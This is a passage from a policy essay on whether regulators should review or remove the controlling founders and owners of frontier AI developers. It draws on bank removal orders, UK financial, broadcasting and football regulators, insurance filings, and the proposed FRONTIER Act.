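The remaining orders concerned people such as appraisers, or people whose jobs were not clear from the orders. All 21 orders from 2008 and 2009, during and just after the financial crisis, were against lower-level staff. About 93 percent of the orders that Lin and Menand could classify were against people who had already left their banks, and the Federal Reserve had not used one to permanently remove a sitting banker since 2001. Lin and Menand describe only one order against a controlling shareholder, a temporary suspension in 2004 of a man who allegedly acted as a front for organized crime.

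The Federal Reserve may be unusually reluctant to remove people. Between 2008 and September 2013 the FDIC issued removal orders against 86 people connected with failed banks, the OCC against 19 and the Federal Reserve against four. The OCC still bars some chief executives. In June 2026 it banned the former head of the First National Bank of Lindsay, in Oklahoma, according to regreport.info's *OCC bars 2 from banking work; terminates 3 previous orders of enforcement* (2026), but his bank had already failed.

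The agencies also have more influence than their formal orders show, since bankers often resign once they learn of an investigation. In 2018 the OCC reportedly forced out two Wells Fargo executives by sending them private rebukes. When the Federal Reserve issued an order against the bank that year, it also announced that Wells Fargo would replace four directors. Regulators have some reason to prefer informal pressure, because a public removal could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money.

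Private pressure probably works best on hired managers, because a board that wants good relations with its regulator can replace them. The board cannot push out a founder who elects it. A formal removal power would therefore matter most against founders, but the Federal Reserve's record contains almost no examples of its use against them.

### The Wells Fargo cases

The OCC pursued eleven former Wells Fargo executives over the bank's fake-accounts scandal. Three of them fought the charges, which the agency filed in January 2020: Claudia Russ Anderson, the risk officer for the division that opened the accounts, and two auditors, David Julian and Paul McLinko. Their hearing opened in September 2021, as Banking Exchange reported in *Former Wells Fargo Execs Face OCC Hearing*.

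The OCC (2025) issued its final decisions on January 14, 2025, six days before the presidency changed hands. It found that Russ Anderson had failed to credibly challenge the bank's incentive pay program from 2013 to 2016, barred her from banking and fined her $10 million. It fined Julian $7 million and McLinko $1.5 million, up from the $2 million and $500,000 it had proposed in 2020. It ordered both to change their conduct but did not ban them from the industry.

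All three appealed, and the OCC sharply reduced or dropped their penalties. In April 2025 it settled with Julian for $100,000 and McLinko for $50,000 (OCC, 2025). In July it was still urging the appeals court to uphold Russ Anderson's fine and ban, according to Law360's *Claudia Russ Anderson v. OCC*, but in October it dropped both. American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* notes that oral arguments were approaching and that the administrative law judge's rulings had drawn harsh criticism. The OCC told Banking Dive that all its actions had been warranted and that it had kept a restriction on Russ Anderson's work in banking.

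The case against her took five years and nine months from the charges to the settlement. She had already left the bank, so the delay did not let her do more damage, but a founder still running a company could do more in that time. The OCC also reversed itself within nine months, which suggests that the result depended partly on who was running the agency, though the weakness of the case on appeal could also explain the reversal.

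### Changes to the grounds for removal

The grounds for removal may soon narrow. In October 2025 the OCC and FDIC proposed a definition of "unsafe or unsound practices". According to the inspector general's section of the FDIC's *Annual Report 2025*, the proposal would focus on threats to solvency, such as a loss of capital, rather than procedural problems. The agencies also proposed to stop considering risks to a bank's reputation. If the definition applies to removals, regulators would have to base more of them on lawbreaking or a breach of duty. The OCC described the Wells Fargo executives' conduct as unsafe or unsound, so similar cases could become harder to bring.

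Lin and Menand want Congress to make a failure of oversight an explicit ground for removal. In a 2021 summary of their article, they argue that the law applies one standard of culpability to everyone in a bank. Executives mostly supervise, so it is harder to prove dishonesty or willful disregard against them than against an employee who falsified a loan file. The change would matter even more at an AI developer, where a founder might never personally train or release a dangerous model.

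### How the UK can object to an existing owner

British financial regulators can act against an owner without proving misconduct. Under *Control Over Authorised Persons*, part of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator can object to someone's control of a licensed financial firm if it "reasonably believes" it has grounds on which it could refuse a new buyer. It can also object if the person gained control without giving a required notice or broke a condition of approval. The regulator must consider whether the person's influence is likely to harm the firm's "sound and prudent management", so it can take future harm into account.

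Regulators may object to an existing controller whether that person acquired their stake before or after the law took effect, according to a transitional rule reproduced in Better Regulation's *Objection to existing controller*. A similar rule for AI developers would cover every founder who already controls one.

The regulator begins with a warning notice, and from that point it can also issue a restriction notice. This can immediately suspend the person's voting rights, block the sale of their shares and stop dividends. If the regulator confirms its objection in a final notice, it can ask a court to order a sale, with the proceeds going to the owner after costs. The owner can challenge both the objection and the restriction in a tribunal, but may have no votes while waiting for the result.

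A restriction notice works only on control that comes from shares or voting power. If Tarn were a British financial firm, a regulator could freeze the 5 percent of votes Ines still has after ten years, but her contractual vetoes would apparently survive. There do not seem to be regular public figures on how often regulators use any of these powers, so it is hard to say whether the powers work better in practice than the American ones.

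### Ofcom's finding on James Murdoch

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, must remain satisfied that broadcasters are fit and proper to hold their licenses. It applied this test to Sky after journalists at the *News of the World* hacked people's phones. The newspaper belonged to the Murdoch family's News Corporation, which was also Sky's largest shareholder. Rupert Murdoch's son James had led the newspaper business and chaired Sky.

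Ofcom considered the conduct of people connected with Sky and their influence over the company. In September 2012 it concluded that Murdoch's handling of the scandal had "repeatedly" fallen short of what it expected of a chief executive and chairman. But it had no evidence that Sky had been involved in the wrongdoing, so it found that Sky remained fit to hold its licenses (The Drum, *Ofcom says BSkyB is 'fit and proper'*, 2012). Murdoch had stepped down as Sky's chair that April but was still a non-executive director (The Register, 2012).

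Ofcom could criticize Murdoch but could not remove him. Steyn (2012), in *Fit and proper regulation*, notes that Ofcom has no legal duty to declare individuals fit and proper unless they hold a license themselves. Its main threat was against Sky, but taking the company off the air over one director would have hurt millions of viewers. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes Ofcom's view that Murdoch's place on the board was a matter for Sky's directors and shareholders.

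This left the decision partly to News Corporation, which could vote as one of those shareholders. At a company with a majority shareholder, the same approach would leave the decision to the person whose fitness is in question. A regulator whose only power was to shut down an AI developer would have the same difficulty as Ofcom, because much of the harm would fall on customers and employees.

### The football owners' test

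The Football Governance Act 2025 created the Independent Football Regulator for the top five tiers of the men's game in England and lets it act against individuals directly. Its rules for existing owners, directors and senior executives took effect on December 12, 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *Football Governance* (2026), and those for new ones followed in May 2026.

Existing owners do not have to apply for approval, but the regulator can test them if it has concerns, according to the government's announcement, *IFR regime to shut out rogue owners*. Pinsent Masons says the regulator needs information that gives it "grounds for concern" about the person's suitability, and that rumor or press speculation alone is not enough. The test covers honesty, integrity and financial soundness. If the regulator finds an owner unsuitable, it must direct them to take steps to sell, and it can order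 an executive to leave. It can also appoint trustees to secure an owner's removal, according to RPC. Clifford Chance's *The New Independent Regulator for English Football* (2026) notes that the Competition Appeal Tribunal can hear challenges.

The first prominent case arose within a year. In 2026 an independent commission found that Manchester City had deliberately circumvented the Premier League's financial rules over nine seasons by inflating revenue and concealing costs. The club denies wrongdoing and is appealing. On October 13 the regulator's chair, David Kogan, said the regulator would wait for the appeal before deciding how to respond (Gallagher, 2026, *Kogan pledges independence as City ownership scrutiny looms*).

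On December 7 the regulator began formal suitability assessments anyway. *Regulator opens suitability assessments over City judgment* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that it is assessing certain people whom the commission named and will take the outcome of the appeal into account. The regulator has not identified them or reached any conclusion. *Football regulator assesses Manchester City officials after more than 100 breaches* (Inquisitr, 2026) cites a BBC report that the club's chairman and chief executive are among them. It is unclear whether the regulator is also assessing the owner.

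The regulator has moved quickly, but only after someone else had investigated and the commission had heard the evidence. The regulator used its legal powers to obtain the full decision. The conduct had gone on for nine seasons. No league polices AI developers in this way, so a regulator would have to find the facts itself or rely on courts, journalists and employees.

### Would a removal power work on an AI founder?

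A removal power would fill the largest gap in change-in-control review. It would cover Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Anthropic's founders even if they bought no shares, and without anyone having to decide whether a merger or pay award counts as a change in control.

A law for AI developers modeled on section 1818(e) should also count harm to the public directly. The section's effect test covers losses to a bank, harm to its depositors and gains to the person facing removal. A founder who used a powerful model against the public might make the company richer instead of causing it losses, although the personal-gain part of the test might still apply.

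Speed is a more serious problem. If Tom Davidson and his coauthors are right that a project's leaders could use advanced AI to seize power, a case lasting almost six years would end too late to stop them. Only an interim measure, such as the American suspension or the British voting freeze, could take effect in time. Lin and Menand found just seven temporary suspensions of sitting bank staff or shareholders in 31 years, and most of those followed a criminal indictment. Officials might be even more hesitant to suspend the head of a trillion-dollar company.

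Faster powers with a lower standard of proof are easier to abuse. The British test of reasonable belief would let officials freeze a founder's votes before any tribunal had heard the evidence. Kogan has promised to resign if ministers interfere with the football regulator, but his successor might not make the same promise. A short limit on any freeze, with a court hearing within days, would be better protection. The ten-day window for seeking a stay of a bank suspension is a reasonable model, although the suspended person has to ask for the hearing.

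### Losing the office but keeping the votes

Suppose a regulator finds Ines unfit to run Tarn. If it can remove her only as director and chief executive, she keeps 200 of the 280 votes. She can elect new directors the same day, and they can appoint a chief executive who will follow her instructions. The powers described above differ a good deal in how far they would prevent this.

| Power | Ines's office | Her votes | Her shares |
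|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from office alone | Loses it | Keeps them | Keeps them |
| American bank order | Loses it | Cannot vote for directors | Keeps them |
| British financial objection | Not directly affected | Can be frozen | A court can order a sale |
| Ofcom in 2012 | Up to the board and shareholders | Keeps them | Keeps them |
| Football regulator | Can lose it | Loses them when she sells | Must take steps to sell |

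Someone under the American order may not vote for a director, and may not solicit, transfer or vote a proxy, so Ines could not sign her votes over to Tom. The ban on taking part "in any manner" in the bank's affairs might also prevent her from voting her own shares on a merger, but this is less clear. She could still sell her shares to a friend or relative, though a buyer of the whole stake would normally need the agency's approval because her supervoting shares form a separate class.

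Taking away Ines's votes also gives control to someone else. Without her 200 votes, 80 remain, and Ruth has 50 of them, or 62.5 percent. Ruth could then elect the whole board without buying anything or being examined. If a court instead ordered Ines to sell her shares, and they became ordinary shares when sold, Ruth would have exactly half the votes. If the shares kept their extra votes, the buyer would have 71.4 percent. A regulator that removes a controller should therefore examine whoever benefits, or it will cause the kind of internal shift in control that it ought to review.

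Removing one person would do little to change who controls Anthropic. If a regulator barred one of the seven founders, the other six would still direct 50.1 percent of the general votes through Founder LLC. The regulator could try to act against the LLC, but the American industry-wide ban normally applies to individuals and covers a business only if the agency specifically finds that it should. If the regulator forced out five founders, the Class F share would disappear after 90 days. The trust would then normally choose four directors, and the Class A shareholders would choose the other three.

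The industry-wide ban might be the most useful part of the American power. Microsoft's job offers helped Sam Altman return to OpenAI in 2023, and a founder barred from every AI developer could not use such an offer as a threat. But officials may hesitate to impose a lifetime ban because it is so severe. The Federal Reserve's orders were more varied in the 1980s. One from 1981 barred a bank president only from his own bank, and several from 1985 lasted two or three years. Lin and Menand recommend a return to fitting the length and scope of a ban to the misconduct. A temporary ban on a founder would also have to suspend his voting rights, or he could run the company through its directors until the ban ended.

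## Would event triggers or periodic re-approval work for AI developers?

A power to remove an unfit controller is of little use unless something prompts officials to examine that person, and change-in-control review does so only when somebody buys into the company. Lawmakers could prompt more examinations through any of four designs, or a combination of them.

- An acquisition trigger alone. Anyone about to buy or receive 25 percent or more of any class of a developer's voting shares needs approval first. People who already control the developer are exempt, as they mostly are at banks.
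- A first review of present controllers. Within six months of the law taking effect, each developer names everyone who can choose its directors, direct its management or veto its main decisions, and officials examine each of them once. A younger developer goes through this when it grows large enough for the law to cover it.
- Event triggers. The law lists internal events, and the developer must notify officials when one happens or is about to happen.
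- Periodic re-approval. Officials examine every controller again on a fixed schedule, say every three years, and an approval lapses unless they renew it.

Only periodic re-approval would routinely detect changes in a person's circumstances that leave company ownership unchanged, such as ruinous new debts. Event triggers would detect shifts in power, but a founder who never set one off would go unexamined unless an initial review came before the triggers.

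### Drafting the list of events

Each item in the list below answers one of the routes by which insiders have gained or tightened control.

| Route | Event | When to notify |
|---|---|---|
| Votes rise by any cause | One person or group reaches 25 or 50 percent of the votes for directors, or any higher percentage that the company's own documents make decisive | 30 days before, or 30 days after if they could not have foreseen it |
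| New rights | A new share class, charter amendment or contract changes who can elect directors or block major decisions | 60 days before |
| Board turnover | Half or more of the directors change within two years | 5 days after |
| Mission trust | Someone amends the trust's powers or the rule for overruling it, or half the trustees change within two years | 60 days before an amendment, 5 days after a change of trustees |
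| Merger within one group | The developer merges with a company under the same controller, or moves its models there | 60 days before |
| Share award | An award could add 5 percentage points or more to one person's votes | 60 days before the grant takes effect |

The odd phrase in the first row is there to cover cases like the Tarn buyback, which lifted Ines and Tom past the 85 percent of votes they needed to abolish the trust. They already had well over half the votes, so a list of only round-number thresholds would miss the one that mattered.

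The second row covers contracts because Ken Moelis could have put his vetoes in a charter, a golden share or a stockholder agreement. If the list named only some of these, founders' lawyers would use the others.

The two-year window for board changes is a compromise. If directors typically serve eight years, a board of seven replaces about 1.75 directors in two years and 3.5 in four, so a four-year window would flag roughly half of all ordinary boards. But under a two-year window, a founder who fills one seat a year never has to notify anyone. Notice comes after the event because OpenAI's 2023 crisis lasted five days, too short for any prior review.

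Most notices should need little review. Officials could borrow the broadcasting regulator's distinction between long and short forms, and start a full review only if someone they have never examined gains control, or if an existing controller becomes harder for others in the company to outvote or dismiss. Other notices would close after 30 days.

### What do scheduled reports catch?

Financial regulators have long experience with schedules, though mostly with scheduled reports and not with fresh approvals.

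American states regulate insurers under laws based on a model from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' association. Anyone who wants to buy control of an insurer needs the state commissioner's approval, and the model presumes control at 10 percent of the votes. After that, an insurer that belongs to a group must register every year. Its registration statement covers who owns and runs the group, the loans, service contracts and reinsurance among the group's companies, and any pledge of the insurer's shares as collateral. A second form summarizes what has changed since the previous year, and the insurer must report material changes in between. The commissioner can use these filings to ask questions or object to a deal within the group, but does not decide again whether the controller is fit.

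While xAI and SpaceX were still private, a statement like this would have shown officials xAI's equipment leases with the investment firm of Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director.

In 2022 insurance regulators, through the NAIC, adopted a list of concerns prompted by private equity firms' move into insurance. One was that an investor with less than 10 percent of an insurer can have a controlling influence through board seats or an investment management contract that is expensive to end. Another was that groups can write their contracts to avoid disclosure. Annual registration had been standard for decades by then, but investors were still getting around it by gaining control through contracts.

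Dishonest controllers are a different problem. Greg Lindberg owned several life insurers in North Carolina, which had to make these filings. In 2024 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy charges over a $2 billion fraud in which, according to prosecutors, he used insurers' money for his own benefit and deceived regulators. That year a jury also convicted him of trying to bribe the state's insurance commissioner to stop a particular official from supervising his companies. Lindberg seems to have feared the official who reviewed the filings more than the filing requirement itself.

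In the UK, most firms that the Financial Conduct Authority licenses must send it a yearly list of their controllers, with each one's percentage of the votes, within four months of the end of their accounting year. Its rules also include a few event triggers. A firm must notify the regulator immediately if it learns of a legal action or investigation that might call a controller's integrity into question, a significant deterioration in a controller's finances, or a substantial change in the governing body of a company that controls it. If OpenAI's business had been a British financial firm, the last trigger would have covered the 2023 changes to the OpenAI nonprofit's board. There do not seem to be public figures on how often the annual lists reveal a controller the regulator did not know about, so it is hard to say how much they add.

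British finance also has something closer to periodic re-approval. Employees in certain influential jobs need a certificate from their firm that they are fit and proper, and it expires after twelve months. Because the firm issues the certificate, a founder-controlled AI developer under a similar rule would be certifying its own founder. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed removing the annual certificate from legislation.

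The best evidence for periodic re-approval comes from broadcasting, where stations renew their licenses every eight years. Control of the Mississippi station WABG changed without being reported, and nobody objected until its license came up for renewal five years later. Renewal can therefore expose a change that a duty to report did not, but in this case it did so late and only because two outsiders objected.

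### Five real events under the four designs

Suppose each design had covered the companies below since January 2023, counting Tesla as an AI developer, and re-approvals were due in January 2026 and January 2029.

| Event | Acquisition trigger alone | First review in 2023 | Event list | Re-approval every three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board change, November 2023 | No | No, it would have examined the directors who then left | Yes, within days | After 25 months |
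| OpenAI's recapitalization, October 2025 | Perhaps, but for Microsoft's stake | No | Yes, beforehand | After 2 months |
| Tesla's award to Musk, November 2025 | Not before the seventh tranche, if at all | Musk himself, if the definition covers him, but not the award | Yes, beforehand, and again at 25 percent of the votes | After 2 months |
| SpaceX's purchase of xAI, February 2026 | Only if the law does not exempt companies under one controller | Musk himself, but not the merger | Yes, beforehand | After 35 months |
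| Anthropic's Class F share, November 2026 | Probably, if it counts newly issued shares class by class | The founders, before they had a majority | Yes, beforehand | After 25 months |

Microsoft is in the second row because it held about 27 percent of OpenAI's commercial company after the recapitalization. An acquisition trigger might therefore have started a review of Microsoft, which cannot choose the board. The Foundation can choose the board, but it would have been exempt as the existing controller.

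The delays in the last column average about 18 months, as expected from a three-year cycle when events fall at random. The worst case is OpenAI, whose new directors took over in November 2023 and would have negotiated and completed the whole recapitalization before any official examined them. A yearly cycle would cut the average delay to six months but could still miss temporary changes. Anthropic's trust lacked its board majority for at least four months in 2026, and a yearly review would have had roughly a one in three chance of falling within that time.

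This comparison favors the event list because I wrote the list with these five events in view, so other cases are a fairer test. The list would have covered Larry Ellison when Oracle's buybacks carried him past 25 percent. It would also have covered xAI when it stopped being a benefit corporation, if that took a charter amendment that altered anyone's rights (it may not have). It would have missed Mira Murati's reported extra board votes if she had them from the start, though the first review would cover those. It would also have missed the lapse of the Anthropic trust's majority, since only one director had left. No item covers Moelis's case, in which his vetoes became important because his own votes fell. A regulator could add items for the last two, but the list would grow and somebody would find another gap.

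Noticing an event doesn't mean officials would have changed it, and it isn't obvious that a reviewer would have refused any of the five. Officials might well have approved Tesla's award, and after the xAI merger they would have found the same man in charge. Review seems most likely to matter through the conditions attached to an approval. The attorneys general never vetoed OpenAI's recapitalization, but their involvement probably kept the nonprofit in control. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

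### Does any AI bill ask who controls the developer?

The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would make developers report their owners but would not let officials judge those owners. Its ownership clause closely follows New York's section 1428. The bill's sponsors include Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and it was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

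| | New York, section 1428 | FRONTIER Act, section 4(k) |
|---|---|---|
| Owners listed, private developer | 5 percent or more, now or in the past five years | The same |
| Owners listed, public developer | 50 percent or more | The same |
| Renewal | Every two years, or on a material change | Every year, or on a material change |
| Penalty | $1,000 a day | $10,000 a day |
| Power to reject an owner | None | None |

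The federal penalty is $3.65 million a year, about what Anthropic took in as revenue every half hour in the third quarter of 2026. The clause covers only developers that, with their affiliates, have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A well-funded company with little to sell, such as Murati's, could stay exempt for a while. Because the thresholds are the same as New York's, the statements would also miss founders whose votes far exceed their shareholdings.

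The bill is much stricter about the organizations that check developers. It would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization with a federal license. To get the license, the organization must show that it is independent from the AI industry, and the government must revoke the license if a material change compromises that independence. Evaluators would therefore face both a first review and an event trigger. If an AI company bought a stake in an evaluator, the evaluator could lose its license, whereas a change in who controls the AI company would only require a new form.

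These evaluators might still notice problems of control, because they would assess the developer's "governance policies and practices" at least every six months. They could presumably report that one person can overrule the safety staff. But their focus would be catastrophic risk, and they would have no mandate to ask whether that person is honest.

Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes its rules on evaluators, who would need no license, on blocking dangerous models through a federal court, and on overriding state laws, but mentions no clause on ownership or control. Neither does the reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable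 and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that the draft leaves out some things Anthropic would like to see in law, so the omission does not show that the company opposes owner review. Anthropic has promised to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, but in response to criticism of other parts.

Illinois has joined California and New York in regulating frontier AI, and all three leading developers have proposed their own plans for a federal law, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. But nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for approving the owners of AI developers. The closest in principle is Ball and Ramakrishnan's (2025) argument for regulating the developer as an entity, rather than its individual models or their uses. Reviewing owners would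 fit that approach, but it goes much further than supervising what the company does.

### Cost and box-ticking

A first review of Anthropic would cover at most 17 people: seven members of Founder LLC, five trustees and seven directors, less the two Amodeis, who are counted twice. After that, the event list would have produced about three notices in 2026, for the September charter amendment, the Class F share, and the arrival of two new trustees among four. At that rate, ten developers would send in about 30 notices a year. The OCC received eight change-in-control notices in its 2025 fiscal year, so 30 would be a lot of work for a new agency, but the cost would be small. If each notice cost the government and the company a combined $1 million, which seems high, the total would be about four hours of Anthropic's revenue.

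Delay would be a bigger burden than paperwork. Anthropic announced its plan for the founders' votes by September and listed in November, so a 60-day review could have run alongside the listing. A review that can be extended to 180 days, as it can for banks, might have delayed the listing until March 2027.

A more damaging objection is that reviews would become box-ticking, and it applies most to re-approval. The OCC did not deny a single notice that year. A second or third review of a founder whose record everyone already knows would seldom find anything, and officials who seldom find anything stop looking hard. Reviews may still deter unsuitable people, who withdraw or never file. A regulator could test whether reviews have any effect by publishing how many filings people withdrew and what conditions it imposed.

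I think an annual report, with a power to reopen an approval when the report gives cause, is better than an approval that expires. The report keeps officials informed about debts, lawsuits and side agreements, while expiry mainly adds a deadline.

### Could founders simply move abroad?

Founders have moved companies to escape rules before, as when Tesla left Delaware for Texas after the Delaware court cancelled Musk's pay award. But such a move changes only which state's corporate law applies. New York's law covers any large developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and the FRONTIER Act similarly applies to activity in American commerce. An owner review drafted this way would depend on where the developer's customers are, so a founder who moved the head office to Abu Dhabi would still need approval to sell to American businesses.

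Review would miss a developer that goes abroad and either mostly uses its models itself or publishes the weights for anyone to download. Many Chinese companies already publish their weights, and no American review of owners would reach them. This weakens the case for strict review somewhat, because a rule that burdened only the developers who stay would help those beyond its reach. The objection is less persuasive against a first review lasting a few months, since few founders would give up the American market to avoid one.

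### Property rights

Founders and investors agreed on who would have the votes, and investors paid prices that reflected that agreement. A law that later threatens those votes changes the bargain, which is a problem for present controllers. It is not much of a problem for new shares, because their buyers know the rule in advance, as a bank's buyer does.

American law allows Congress to disturb existing control. In *North American Co. v. SEC* (1946), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that made utility holding companies give up many of the companies they controlled. It rejected the claim that this took the owners' property without compensation, largely because the owners would keep the value of what they gave up. On that reasoning, a forced sale at a fair price looks safer than an indefinite freeze on votes. Anthropic's Class F share is unusual because it carries no claim on profits. Cancelling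 it would take a great deal of power from the founders but no dividends, and a court would have to decide what, if anything, the government owed them.

A statute could reduce the uncertainty by stating exactly what an approved controller is entitled to, and from when. Otherwise, a founder could not know whether officials can withdraw an approval at will or must prove a case first.

### What would officials test for?

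No agreed standard exists for who is fit to control a powerful AI system. The bank regulators' checks would reveal little about how someone would use a model that can find security flaws or design a pathogen. If the law left "fit" undefined, each official would apply their own view of what AI is for.

A workable standard might have two parts. The first is a narrow list of disqualifying conduct: fraud, lying to a regulator, concealing a financial interest in the developer's contracts, or knowingly breaking a binding safety commitment. The second is who could stop the controller, and whether the controller could remove them. This is easier to judge than character. At Tarn, nobody could outvote Ines. At Anthropic, the trust's directors could normally dismiss the chief executive, and the founders seem to need the employees' help to overrule the trust. If a controller fails the second part, officials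 could ask them to accept an independent director or a longer notice period for changing the trust, without finding anything wrong with them.

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) gives a reason to doubt even this. It compares Google's conventional structure with those of OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three end up resolving tensions in favor of financial interest. If so, it matters less who controls an AI developer than how much money it has to raise. This is a strong argument against expecting owner review to make companies put their missions first. It has little relevance to controllers who commit fraud or misuse the company's models, and the review is mainly meant for those cases.

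### Could a government use the review against a company it dislikes?

Recent events support this objection best. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one such designation unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld a parallel one by two votes to one, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That is close to finding that the wrong people control the company, and it came out of a contract dispute.

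The government has also gained a say over which models reach the public. A June executive order set up a "voluntary framework" for sharing new models with the government before release. The order disclaims any licensing, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory system that had no statute behind it. But on June 12 the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. LawAI calls this use of export controls unprecedented. OpenAI then limited its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026, Lawfare) describes the result as a de facto licensing system. The administration finalized the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American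 Progress 2026), so developers' critics and rivals cannot check whether officials treat everyone alike.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June action had more to do with the feud over military use than with fear of the model. That is a guess about motives, and officials did have real concerns about the model's cybersecurity capabilities. But the motive hardly matters for the design of a review, because an administration with a genuine concern and a grudge can act on both at once, and outsiders will not be able to tell them apart.

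Under the event list, Anthropic would have needed approval in the fall of 2026 for Founder LLC's 50.1 percent of the votes, while it was fighting the same government in court and a listing worth many billions depended on the decision. Without refusing approval, officials could have kept asking questions until the company reconsidered its position on autonomous weapons. The James Madison Institute makes this argument about vetting models, where the government can extract concessions because it can block a developer's revenue. The threat is more personal when the government vets owners, because the founder could lose the company.

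Periodic re-approval would be worse than event triggers. On a three-year cycle, each founder would need the administration's consent to keep control of the company at least once in every four-year presidential term. Founders might become more careful about criticizing the government well before their re-approval date.

A reasonable reply is that the administration put pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI without any power to review owners, so refusing to create that power does not protect founders from a hostile government. A statute with a closed list of grounds, short deadlines and court review could be less arbitrary than what exists now. The FRONTIER Act tries to do this for models. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order restricting a dangerous model would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary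 of Commerce made a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, a federal court could review it, and Congress would receive a copy. Federal officials could not restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk in any other way.

Similar limits would suit owner review, with a few additions. If officials missed the deadline, the approval should take effect automatically, as it does for a bank's buyer. Officials should also publish the reasons for their decisions. The law should forbid conditions about what a company publishes or which government contracts it accepts, since the broadcasting regulator's approval of the Paramount deal shows how such promises can enter a review. These limits would not affect export controls or procurement. Cimino made the same point about Anthropic's own bill, which would leave the government's national security powers in place. A statute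 would therefore add a safer way to review owners, but the government would keep its existing powers.

It is harder to decide how fast officials should be able to act against owners than against models. Mowshowitz argues that officials have to block a dangerous model first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with AI can't be undone. The administration restored Anthropic's models on July 1, less than three weeks after the restriction, so an unjustified block on a model can be fairly short. But a founder who wrongly loses her votes for a year may come back to a new board, a new strategy and a merged company. This favors hearing the founder first in nearly every case and limiting any immediate freeze to a few days.

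Misuse would do the most damage in the first review, because every controller in the industry would come before the same administration at once. Congress could reduce that risk by passing the law in one presidential term and starting the review in the next, so that those drafting the grounds for refusal would not know who would apply them. That would leave the present controllers unexamined until 2029 at the earliest. By then some of them may be too powerful for a regulator to refuse, which is the best argument for accepting the risk and starting sooner.
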